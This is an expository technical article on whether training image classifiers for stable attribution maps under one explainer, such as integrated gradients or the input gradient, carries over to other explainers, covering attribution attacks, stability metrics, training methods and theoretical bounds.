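# Whether stability trained for one attribution method transfers to other explainers

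## Explainers, their instability and training against it

An attribution method, or explainer, scores each feature of a single input by how much it contributed to a trained model's output. When the model is a neural network that classifies images, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form an attribution map, which is laid over the image as a heatmap. Dozens of explainers exist, and engineers use them to check whether a prediction depends on the object in the image or on something incidental.

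Attribution maps are unstable. A change to the input too small to notice can substantially alter the map without changing the prediction. Researchers demonstrated this in 2017, and by 2019 they were training networks to resist it. Such training usually targets one explainer, but the person who later reads a map may be using another. This raises the question of whether stability trained for one explainer carries over to others and, where it does not, what the training changed in the network.

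*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu et al., 2019) gives a typical example. An ordinarily trained network correctly classifies a photograph as a windflower, and an invisible perturbation does not change that prediction. But only one of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution scores before the perturbation (0.1%) is still in the top 1,000 afterwards. On networks trained with two versions of the paper's stability training, the overlap is 58.8% and 60.1%.

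This is a serious defect for someone who relies on the map, even though every prediction was right. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), who first stated the problem in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a network that labels a tissue image malignant and a map that marks one region of it. A clinician may take the biopsy there. If a second image, indistinguishable from the first and also labelled malignant, produces a map that marks a different region, the clinician has no good reason to prefer either site. The example is close to practice. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, cite a study in which retina specialists who saw predictions with attribution maps were more accurate than both unassisted readers and the model alone.

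### What each explainer computes

Write $f(x)$ for the network's score for the class in question and $x_1,\dots,x_d$ for the features of the input. The simplest explainer is the input gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each feature:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

It measures how much a tiny change in pixel $i$ would move the score. Many implementations take the absolute value.

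The gradient can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but it has been flat since $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, to the actual input:

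$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals the full rise in $f$. In general, the scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

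SmoothGrad attacks a different weakness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient at one pixel while they moved between two images that look the same to a person, and found it fluctuating sharply although the network classified every image on the way correctly. They therefore average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x+\epsilon_j),\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

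SmoothGrad's maps were clearest with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and averaging more than about 50 noisy copies changed little. Which theorems apply depends on whether the method averages signed gradients or their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, while the average of absolute values, which many people also call SmoothGrad, is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

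Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, $A^1,A^2,\dots$, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its cells, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

$$L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

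where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps are blobs and gradient maps are speckle.

LIME needs no derivatives. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches blanked out. It then runs the network on each copy and fits a linear model $\varphi_0+\sum_i\varphi_i z_i$ to the outputs, where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and a penalty keeps the linear model simple. The coefficient $\varphi_i$ is the score for patch $i$.

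SHAP borrows its rule from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's expected output when it has only the features in the set $S$ to go on. Then

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

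with $F$ the set of all features. In words: bring the features in one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is hopeless for an image, so everyone uses an approximation, and two of the approximations have little in common.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is LIME's regression with the penalty removed and the weights changed. A copy with $|z|$ features present gets the weight $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)\big]$, and with these weights a regression over all possible copies returns the Shapley values exactly. In its usual form it fills in missing features with reference values. Like LIME, it uses the network's outputs and nothing else. GradSHAP uses gradients:

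$$\varphi_i=\mathbb E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

with $x'$ drawn at random from the data and $\alpha$ at random from 0 to 1. This is integrated gradients averaged over many reference inputs. It is also a later arrival: *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the estimators discussed in the original SHAP paper, among them KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, and GradSHAP is not one of them. Papers nonetheless report results for either under the single word "SHAP". For the question of transfer the difference is large, since a network trained on integrated gradients that also gives stable GradSHAP maps has passed a test on a close relative, and one that gives stable KernelSHAP maps has passed a test on something of another kind.

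| Explainer | What it takes from the network | At which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | derivatives of the score | the input itself |
| SmoothGrad | derivatives of the score | noisy copies near the input |
| Integrated gradients | derivatives of the score | a line from the reference input |
| GradSHAP | derivatives of the score | random points on lines from many reference inputs |
| Grad-CAM | last-layer feature maps and derivatives with respect to them | the input itself |
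| LIME | outputs | copies with patches blanked out |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | copies with features replaced by reference values |

Gradient-based explainers differentiate the network's output, while perturbation-based explainers compare its outputs on altered inputs. Training that stabilises the network in a small neighbourhood of each image acts directly on the points where the input gradient and SmoothGrad with light noise evaluate it. A perturbation-based explainer may instead evaluate the network on a copy of the image with half its patches missing, which lies far outside that neighbourhood.

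Comparisons also include a few other explainers. Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences from a reference input and passes them backwards through the layers. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back. Attention maps exist only for transformers, networks in which every layer computes weights for how much each position in the input draws on every other. A map can show the last layer's weights directly or multiply the weights through all layers, a method called attention rollout.

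### The attribution attack

To find out how unstable a map is, researchers look for the worst small change. Write $A(x)$ for the attribution map at $x$ and $D$ for some measure of the difference between two maps. The attribution attack that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced is the problem

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(A(x),\,A(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)=\arg\max_c f_c(x).$$

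The first constraint lets no pixel move by more than $\varepsilon$. The second keeps the predicted class.

The attacker searches by gradient ascent on $D$. Each step computes how $D$ responds to a change in every pixel, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises $D$, and clips any change larger than $\varepsilon$. After 300 steps, the attack returns the image with the most altered map among those that kept their label. $D$ has to be differentiable, so an attack on the top $k$ pixels lowers the sum of their scores instead of counting how many drop out. Attacking a gradient map also requires second derivatives. These are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Attackers therefore replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, during the search, and then apply the perturbed image to the original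 network.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the input gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. All three methods were vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the most robust. Even random noise of the same size ($\varepsilon=8$) left, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000. In one image, a targeted attack moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it without changing the label. Singh and colleagues show that maps from integrated gradients, GradSHAP and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, can also be changed to match a chosen pattern, so the weakness is not limited to one method.

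Its source, for gradient maps at least, is the shape of the function. To first order,

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has $H=0$ and a map that never moves. A deep network bends, and the more sharply it bends at $x$, the further a small $\delta$ can turn the gradient. The direction that turns the gradient most need not be the one that moves the score most, which is how the map can change while the label stays put.

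### Measuring how far a map has moved

Three measures recur. The top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that stay in the top $k$ after the change. Kendall's tau covers the whole ranking. It is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs, and it runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. Chen and colleagues preferred it to the better-known Spearman correlation, which stayed high on two of their datasets for maps that looked quite different.

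Sensitivity R comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. It scales both maps to length 1 and takes the distance between them, which equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$ for maps at an angle $\theta$:

$$R=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \left\|\frac{A(x)}{\|A(x)\|}-\frac{A(x+\delta)}{\|A(x+\delta)\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|l(x)-l(x+\delta)\|.$$

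The second term, where $l$ is the network's log-probabilities, penalizes the attacker for changing the prediction. R is close to 0 for a stable map and can approach 2 for one that flips. A lower R is better, whereas higher values are better for the other two measures.

Take a map with five features whose scores change as follows.

| Feature | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
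| Score after | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The top two are a and b before the change and b and e afterwards. Only b stays in the top two, so the top-2 intersection is 50%. Of the ten pairs, five keep their order (ac, ad, bc, bd, be) and five swap (ab, ae, cd, ce, de), so Kendall's tau is $(5-5)/10=0$. The differences between the rows are 2, −1, 2, 0 and −3, and their squares sum to 18. Each row has squared length 55. Without the prediction term, $R=\sqrt{18/55}\approx0.57$, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees between the rows.

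Depending on the measure, the same change therefore appears as the loss of half the top features, a ranking unrelated to the old one, or a moderate change of direction. Results from papers that use different measures are not directly comparable, and an improvement on one of the three may not be an improvement on another. All three ignore overall scale, so doubling every score would not affect them. Mehrpanah and colleagues defend this by arguing that software normalises a map before anyone looks at it, so a change of direction is closer to a change of meaning.

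### Two ways to train for stability

Two training methods started the field, and much of the later work takes one or both as a point of comparison. Robust Attribution Regularization, by Chen and colleagues, came first. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $\ell$, a measure of prediction error, small on the training data. Their method adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big].$$

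The formula differs in two ways from the integrated gradients that a user would look at. It explains the loss instead of the class score, and its path runs from the training image $x$ to a nearby perturbed image $x'$, so $x$ itself serves as the reference input. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that when $x$ is the reference, the map at $x$ is zero everywhere, so the size of the map at $x'$ is the change in the map. The penalty is the largest such change that an allowed perturbation can produce. A user's map normally starts from a black image, though, so the penalty affects that map only indirectly.

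The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. Suppose a perturbation makes one pixel add 3 to the loss and another subtract 3. The absolute values sum to 6, so training penalizes the change, whereas a plain sum would be 0 and add no penalty. By completeness, the plain sum equals $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, so using it with $\lambda=1$ turns the whole objective into adversarial training, the standard defence that trains on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that training for robust predictions already exerts some control over attributions, but this control is weak because large contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

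Each training step first runs an inner attack that searches for an $x'$ that makes the penalty large, then updates $\theta$ to reduce the loss and the penalty at that point. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, combines the penalty with adversarial training by also computing the prediction loss on the perturbed image.

On the Flower dataset, the average top-1000 intersection under attack rose from 8.12% for ordinary training to 64.68% and 66.33% for the two versions of Chen and colleagues' method, while accuracy fell from 86.76% to 85.29% and 82.35%. Adversarial training alone, with no attribution penalty, reached 55.87%, so most of the gain came without any explainer in the objective. Chen and colleagues describe their networks as consistently better than adversarially trained ones. This holds for top-$k$ intersection but not entirely for Kendall's tau, on which the first version scores 0.7591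 on Flower against 0.7784 for adversarial training and is also slightly behind on Fashion-MNIST. They also report that the optimisation never really succeeded. On handwritten digits, the prediction loss settled around 1 while the penalty stayed between 10 and 20.

That difficulty was part of the motive for the second method, Attributional Robustness Training or ART, by Singh and colleagues. ART leaves integrated gradients out of the training and works on the input gradient $g^y$ of the correct class $y$. Its starting point is an inequality:

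$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g^y(x+\delta)-g^y(x)\|\ \le\ 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g^y(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon.$$

The proof is the triangle inequality. If the gradient map stays close to the image at every point nearby, then it cannot travel much further than the image does, and the image hardly moves. So ART trains the gradient to look like the picture. It measures the gap between them by direction, $d(g,x)=1-\cos(g,x)$, and minimises a triplet loss, a kind of loss that pulls one thing towards an anchor and pushes another away:

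$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-[\,d(g^{i^*},x)-d(g^{y},x)\,]\big)\Big).$$

The loss uses the image as the anchor, pulling the gradient of the correct class towards it and pushing away the gradient of $i^*$, the highest-scoring wrong class. As in the first method, an inner search finds the perturbed image where $L_{\text{attr}}$ is highest, and the network trains on that image with the usual classification loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{attr}}$.

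The inequality motivates this loss but doesn't guarantee the result, because the inequality concerns distances and the loss controls only angles. Ivankay and colleagues also object that black pixels add nothing to the product of gradient and image, whatever their gradient. The objection is only partly right, because gradient on black pixels still lengthens $g$, which lowers the cosine, so ART discourages it. But the loss doesn't depend on which black pixels that gradient falls on, so the map can still change somewhat in a picture with a large dark background.

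Ivankay and colleagues also wrote down the general form of which both methods are special cases:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{x}\Big\{\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(A(\tilde x),\,A(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

Training runs the attribution attack against the network and penalises the attack's success. The explainer chosen as $A$ in this formula is the target explainer, which is integrated gradients for Robust Attribution Regularization and the input gradient for ART. Any other explainer is a held-out explainer. Transfer is a gain in a held-out explainer's stability that results from the training. By this definition, even the main tests of ART are transfer tests, since they attack integrated gradients.

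The alternative is masking, in which the target explainer's maps become stable but the function is no more stable than before, and other explainers do not share the improvement. For example, a network's score could rise in steps, with the same slight slope on every step. The input gradient would then be the same almost everywhere, so gradient maps would be stable. But the score would still rise as much as before, in jumps, and a perturbation that moves the input or one of its altered copies across a jump would change the outputs from which LIME and KernelSHAP compute their attributions. A training objective that uses only gradients would not penalize these jumps.

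### Stability, agreement and faithfulness

Attributional robustness means that an explainer's map at $x$ resembles the same explainer's map at $x+\delta$. People often confuse it with two other properties.

Agreement between two explainers at the same input is generally poor. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement does not imply that either explanation is wrong. In their example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients give the two features $\tfrac12$ each when measured from $(0,0)$, but 0 and 1 when measured from $(1,0)$. Both results are correct for their baselines. Agreement also does not imply stability, or stability agreement. Two explainers may each be stable but always disagree, or they may agree at both $x$ and $x+\delta$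 even though their explanations changed completely between the two. A transfer test therefore compares each explainer with itself before and after the perturbation, and does not require the two explainers' maps to look alike.

Faithfulness is the relation between a map and the model's behaviour. One way to measure it is infidelity: alter the input by a random amount $I$, use the map to predict the change in output, and average the squared error,

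$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top A(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

A procedure that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable and worthless. Guided backpropagation comes close to this, since its maps look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. More commonly, an explainer is accurate but unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their attacks do not break the explainers. The gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and the two maps differ because the network behaves differently at each. On that view, an explainer whose maps stayed the same would conceal this difference, and the right fix is to change the network. Chen and colleagues tried to do this, but they acknowledge that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

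Chen and colleagues noticed that maps from their trained networks fit human perception better, with the flower standing out where the highlights had previously been scattered. In ART, such a resemblance is partly built in, because the loss rewards a gradient that looks like the image. The likeness therefore reflects the training objective and is not good evidence that the network attends to the right things.

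## What proofs show for explainers built from input gradients

The input gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all use the gradient $g$ of the class score, and differ mainly in where they evaluate it. Theorems show that if $g$ changes slowly wherever the explainers evaluate it, all three maps are stable. But a network can have stable integrated gradients or stable SmoothGrad maps even when its gradient is very unstable.

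### The curvature bound

A small shift $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, and the input Hessian $H$, as a symmetric matrix, stretches a vector by at most its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. From this, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, obtain their Theorem 3, for shifts of length at most $r$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\ \lesssim\ r\,\max_i|\xi_i|,$$

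where $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$ at $x$. The bound is only approximate, because it uses the curvature at $x$ and ignores how the curvature changes nearby. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the approximation by integrating the Hessian along a curve from $x$ to the perturbed input. For a straight line this gives

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le M\|\delta\|,$$

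with $M$ the largest absolute eigenvalue anywhere on the line. If the same $M$ holds throughout a region without gaps or dents, it is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient there. Current work still relies on this connection. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue to argue, under idealised assumptions about training near convergence, that higher learning rates produce more stable gradient maps.

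These bounds measure $\delta$ by its Euclidean length, but attackers usually limit the change to each pixel. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has length 12, which makes the eigenvalue bound very loose. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) replaces it with $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$, where $P=HH^\top$, for changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. For such an image, the new bound is 388 times smaller than the eigenvalue bound if all the curvature belongs to one pixel. The new bound still assumes that the gradient changes linearly across all allowed perturbations.

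ReLU networks need separate treatment because $H$ is zero except at the kinks between linear pieces, where the gradient jumps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the gradient may then have no finite Lipschitz constant. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) instead bound the change in the gradient by the network's weights and the number of kinks between the two inputs. In their toy network with two ReLU units, the gradient turns by 90 degrees along a path that crosses two kinks, while the output stays constant.

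Penalising the Hessian of the ReLU score would therefore have no effect. Wang and colleagues instead penalise an approximate Hessian of the training loss. The loss's curvature comes from the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, so this Hessian does not measure the kinks directly either.

Replacing ReLU with softplus smooths the kinks. Softplus has a parameter $\beta$ and a second derivative of at most $\beta/4$, so for fixed weights a smaller $\beta$ gives a smaller bound on the Hessian. Dombrowski and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5 cut the measured Hessian norm from 504 to 39. The correlation between gradient maps before and after adding random noise rose from 0.34 to 0.67, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.5%.

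The condition about fixed weights matters because the same paper shows that a network with small $\beta$ can compute exactly the same function as one with large $\beta$ if its weights are rescaled to compensate. Training did not produce these rescaled solutions, but no theorem rules them out.

### Changes of direction

The bounds so far limit the absolute size of a change in the attribution map. Dividing a network's score by ten makes these bounds ten times smaller but does not affect top-$k$ intersection, Kendall's tau or sensitivity R. A theorem about these measures must also keep the map's norm from becoming too small.

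Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a bound of this kind. They also found that an attacker can perturb an image so that its map resembles almost any chosen picture. For each of six explainers, they perturbed 100 images so that each one's map imitated the map of a different image. Every image kept its predicted class, and the vector of class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001.

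Because the attack holds the output constant, the original and perturbed images lie on the same level surface, the set of inputs with a given score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction can change only if the surface bends. Write $n(x)=g(x)/\|g(x)\|$ for the direction. For a softplus network whose gradient has length at least $c$ on the relevant part of the surface, the theorem and its proof give

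$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\ \le\ |\kappa_{\max}|\,d_S(p,q)\ \le\ \frac{\beta\,C}{c}\,d_S(p,q).$$

Here $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface, $C$ depends on the weights, and $d_S$ is the distance between $p$ and $q$ along the surface. If the surface folds, $d_S$ may be much larger than the visible difference between the images. The bound also grows as $c$ shrinks, because a tiny absolute change can reverse the gradient's direction where the gradient is nearly zero.

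As a remedy, the 2019 paper replaced ReLU with softplus only while computing the explanation, which made attacks on the maps much less successful. For a network with one layer, this method is the same as averaging the gradient over noise, as SmoothGrad does; for deeper networks, the similarity has only been observed in experiments. The network still uses ReLU to make its predictions, so the added stability is a property of the explainer.

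### Integrated gradients depend on the whole path

Write $b$ for the reference input and $\bar g(x)$ for the average gradient on the line from $b$ to $x$. Then $\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-b)\odot\bar g(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A shift of $x$ changes both factors:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{IG}(x)=\delta\odot\bar g(x+\delta)+(x-b)\odot\big[\bar g(x+\delta)-\bar g(x)\big].$$

Suppose the gradient has length at most $G$ and Lipschitz constant $M$ on both lines and the thin region between them. The first term is then at most $G\|\delta\|$. For the second, consider the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. Its reference end stays fixed, so it moves by only $\alpha\delta$, and the gradient there changes by at most $M\alpha\|\delta\|$. Averaging over $\alpha$ gives $M\|\delta\|/2$. Together,

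$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|\ \le\ G\|\delta\|+\tfrac12\,M\,\max_i|x_i-b_i|\,\|\delta\|.$$

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves the corresponding result for each feature separately, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for one part of a modified method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to a single-layer network.

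So gradient stability transfers to integrated gradients, provided that $M$ holds along the whole path. Most stability training controls the gradient only near the training images. With a black reference, the path runs through darker and darker copies of the image. If the image contains a white pixel, a copy dimmed by more than about 3% is outside the usual box of 8/255 per pixel. The 3% of the path nearest the image accounts for only about 6% of the $M$ term, even though points near $x$ move most. Training may well smooth the function elsewhere too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

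The transfer can fail when the path runs alongside a kink in the function. The 2022 study uses $f(y_1,y_2)=|y_1-y_2|$ with reference $(0,0)$. The inputs $(1,1+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2})$ and $(1,1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2})$, just above and below the diagonal, have the same output, but the first feature's score is −1 for the first input and 1 for the second. Each path runs alongside the kink for its whole length, so averaging along it does not remove this difference.

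In that example the gradient at the input is unstable too. But suppose the kink disappears before the path reaches the input:

$$f(y_1,y_2)=y_1+y_2+\varphi(y_1+y_2)\,|y_1-y_2|,$$

where $\varphi$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as its argument rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Around $(1,1)$ the function is exactly $y_1+y_2$, and its gradient is $(1,1)$ everywhere nearby. Training for a stable gradient in that neighbourhood would have nothing to correct. Yet as the input crosses the diagonal there, integrated gradients jump from about $(0.5,1.5)$ to about $(1.5,0.5)$, which reverses the order of the features.

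Limits on the weights, by contrast, restrict curvature throughout the input space. For fully connected softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Hessian norm everywhere by a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. This gives an $M$ that is valid on every path but usually too large to be useful. With six layers of norm 10, the largest product alone is $10^{12}$, whereas the Hessian norms they measured on their six-layer convolutional networks were in the tens or hundreds.

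Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They trained one network with softplus activations, weight decay and a penalty on the Hessian. Under random noise, the correlation between its original and perturbed maps was 0.73 for the gradient and 0.82 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.32 and 0.53 for an ordinary ReLU network. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attribution attack, but the gain extended to integrated gradients, which the training objective did not include.

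### SmoothGrad is partly stable on any network

SmoothGrad is the gradient of the smoothed function $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\,[f(x+\eta)]$, with noise $\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$. If the curvature bound $M$ holds wherever the noise reaches, changing the input by $\delta$ changes SmoothGrad by at most $M\|\delta\|$. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that, for any explainer averaged over noise, the averaged explainer's largest change at $x$ is at most the average of the original explainer's largest changes at the noisy copies of $x$.

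But the noise can move inputs outside the region that training controls, as the path of integrated gradients can. At the recommended level, the noise has a standard deviation at least three times the usual training radius of 8/255, so almost every noisy copy is outside the box of that radius around the image.

SmoothGrad also has a guarantee of its own, which needs no limit on the network's curvature. Wang and colleagues show that the Hessian of the blurred function is

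$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb E\big[(\eta\eta^\top-\sigma^2I)\,f(x+\eta)\big].$$

If the model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, each of the two terms contributes at most $F/\sigma^2$. SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is then at most $2F/\sigma^2$, however the model was trained.

This guarantee is weak for photographs. With probabilities as outputs, $F=1$, and noise of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the constant is 200. A similar calculation limits the length of any SmoothGrad map to about 8, so two maps can differ by at most about 16. The bound therefore adds nothing for shifts longer than 0.08, because 200 times the shift then exceeds 16. An attack of 8/255 per pixel on a 224 × 224 image can have length 12.

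*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives another bound, using the largest gradient length $G$ instead of the largest output. Its stated Lipschitz constant, $G/(2\sigma)$, is too small. For $f(x)=|x|$ the gradient is −1 or 1, so $G=1$, but the SmoothGrad map changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at the kink. The proof omits a factor of 2 when it converts a difference between two probability densities into their total variation distance. Restoring the factor gives $G/\sigma$, and a more direct argument gives $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$, which $|x|$ attains. The corrected bound still shows that SmoothGrad can be stable even where the curvature is infinite.

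Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, apply the same idea to the direction of a map. They average any bounded explainer over a ball of radius $r$ around the input. A small shift of the ball leaves most of it in place, so most of the average stays the same. Let $h(x)$ be the averaged map, $B$ the largest length of the original maps, and $V$ the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls, divided by the volume of one ball. Their theorem puts the cosine similarity of the two averaged maps at no less than

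$$\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+B^2V^2}}.$$

This formula's guarantee is too strong. In the earlier example $f(x)=|x|$, with the gradient as explainer and inputs $-r$ and $r$, the two balls touch at the kink, so $V=2$, and the averaged gradients are −1 and 1. Their cosine similarity is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45. The formula assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to $h(x)$, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. The correct bound is $\sqrt{1-B^2V^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$ when $BV<\|h(x)\|$, and there is no guarantee for larger $BV$. With that correction, the certificate holds for any network, however it was trained.

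Part of SmoothGrad's stability would therefore also appear on an ordinary network, and that part is not transfer. Its size varies. In experiments by Yeh and colleagues on gradient maps multiplied by the input, smoothing cut the largest change from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10. So a transfer test should compare SmoothGrad on the trained network with SmoothGrad on an ordinary one, at the same noise level.

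Wang and Kong report figures that allow such a comparison, using their uniform version of the smoothing:

| Top-$k$ intersection under attack | Ordinary network | Network trained with Robust Attribution Regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.345 | 0.658 |
| Smoothed input gradient | 0.385 | 0.626 |

Smoothing alone raises the score by 0.04 on the ordinary network, while training for stable integrated gradients raises the smoothed map's score by 0.24. In this experiment, most of the smoothed map's stability on the trained network came from training. Smoothing made the trained network's maps slightly less stable.

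### A function with stable integrated gradients and an unstable gradient

The reverse implication fails even for a smooth function of one variable. Take

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x),$$

with reference input 0. The graph is a straight line with ripples only 0.01 high, but the ripples are steep. Over a shift of 0.003, the gradient can go from about 11 to about −9.

Integrated gradients barely register the ripples. With one feature, completeness makes the score equal to $f(x)-f(0)$, which is $f(x)$ itself. A shift of 0.003 changes it by at most

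$$0.003+0.02\sin(1.5)\approx0.023.$$

The curvature bound still holds here, but it is loose. At $x=1$, with $G=11$ and $M=10{,}000$, it allows a change of about 15. Low curvature is sufficient for stable integrated gradients but not necessary, because positive and negative slopes cancel along the path.

SmoothGrad cancels them too. With $\sigma=0.01$ its expected value is

$$1+10\,e^{-50}\cos(1000x),$$

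which is 1 to more than 20 decimal places. That is the value for infinitely many noisy copies, however. With 50 copies, the average typically misses 1 by about 1, and bringing the typical error down to 0.1 takes about 5,000. The sample-size bound of Agarwal and colleagues grows in the same way, with the square of the largest gradient divided by the permitted error. Theorems about SmoothGrad's expected map thus overstate the stability of the map that a user computes.

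Adding a second feature shows how the gradient's direction can change. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(1000x_1)+2x_2$ near $(1,1)$, shifting $x_1$ by 0.003 can change the gradient from roughly $(11,2)$ to roughly $(-9,2)$. Sensitivity R without its prediction term is then about 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. For integrated gradients, the same measure is at most about 0.01.

A training objective that rewarded only stable integrated gradients would barely penalize these ripples. This is not clearly masking, though, because the function's values are stable and SmoothGrad with enough copies agrees with integrated gradients. The plain gradient is also correct, but the slope it describes holds only over a tiny distance. So when stability fails to transfer to the plain gradient, the cause may be fine ripples that have almost no effect on the output.

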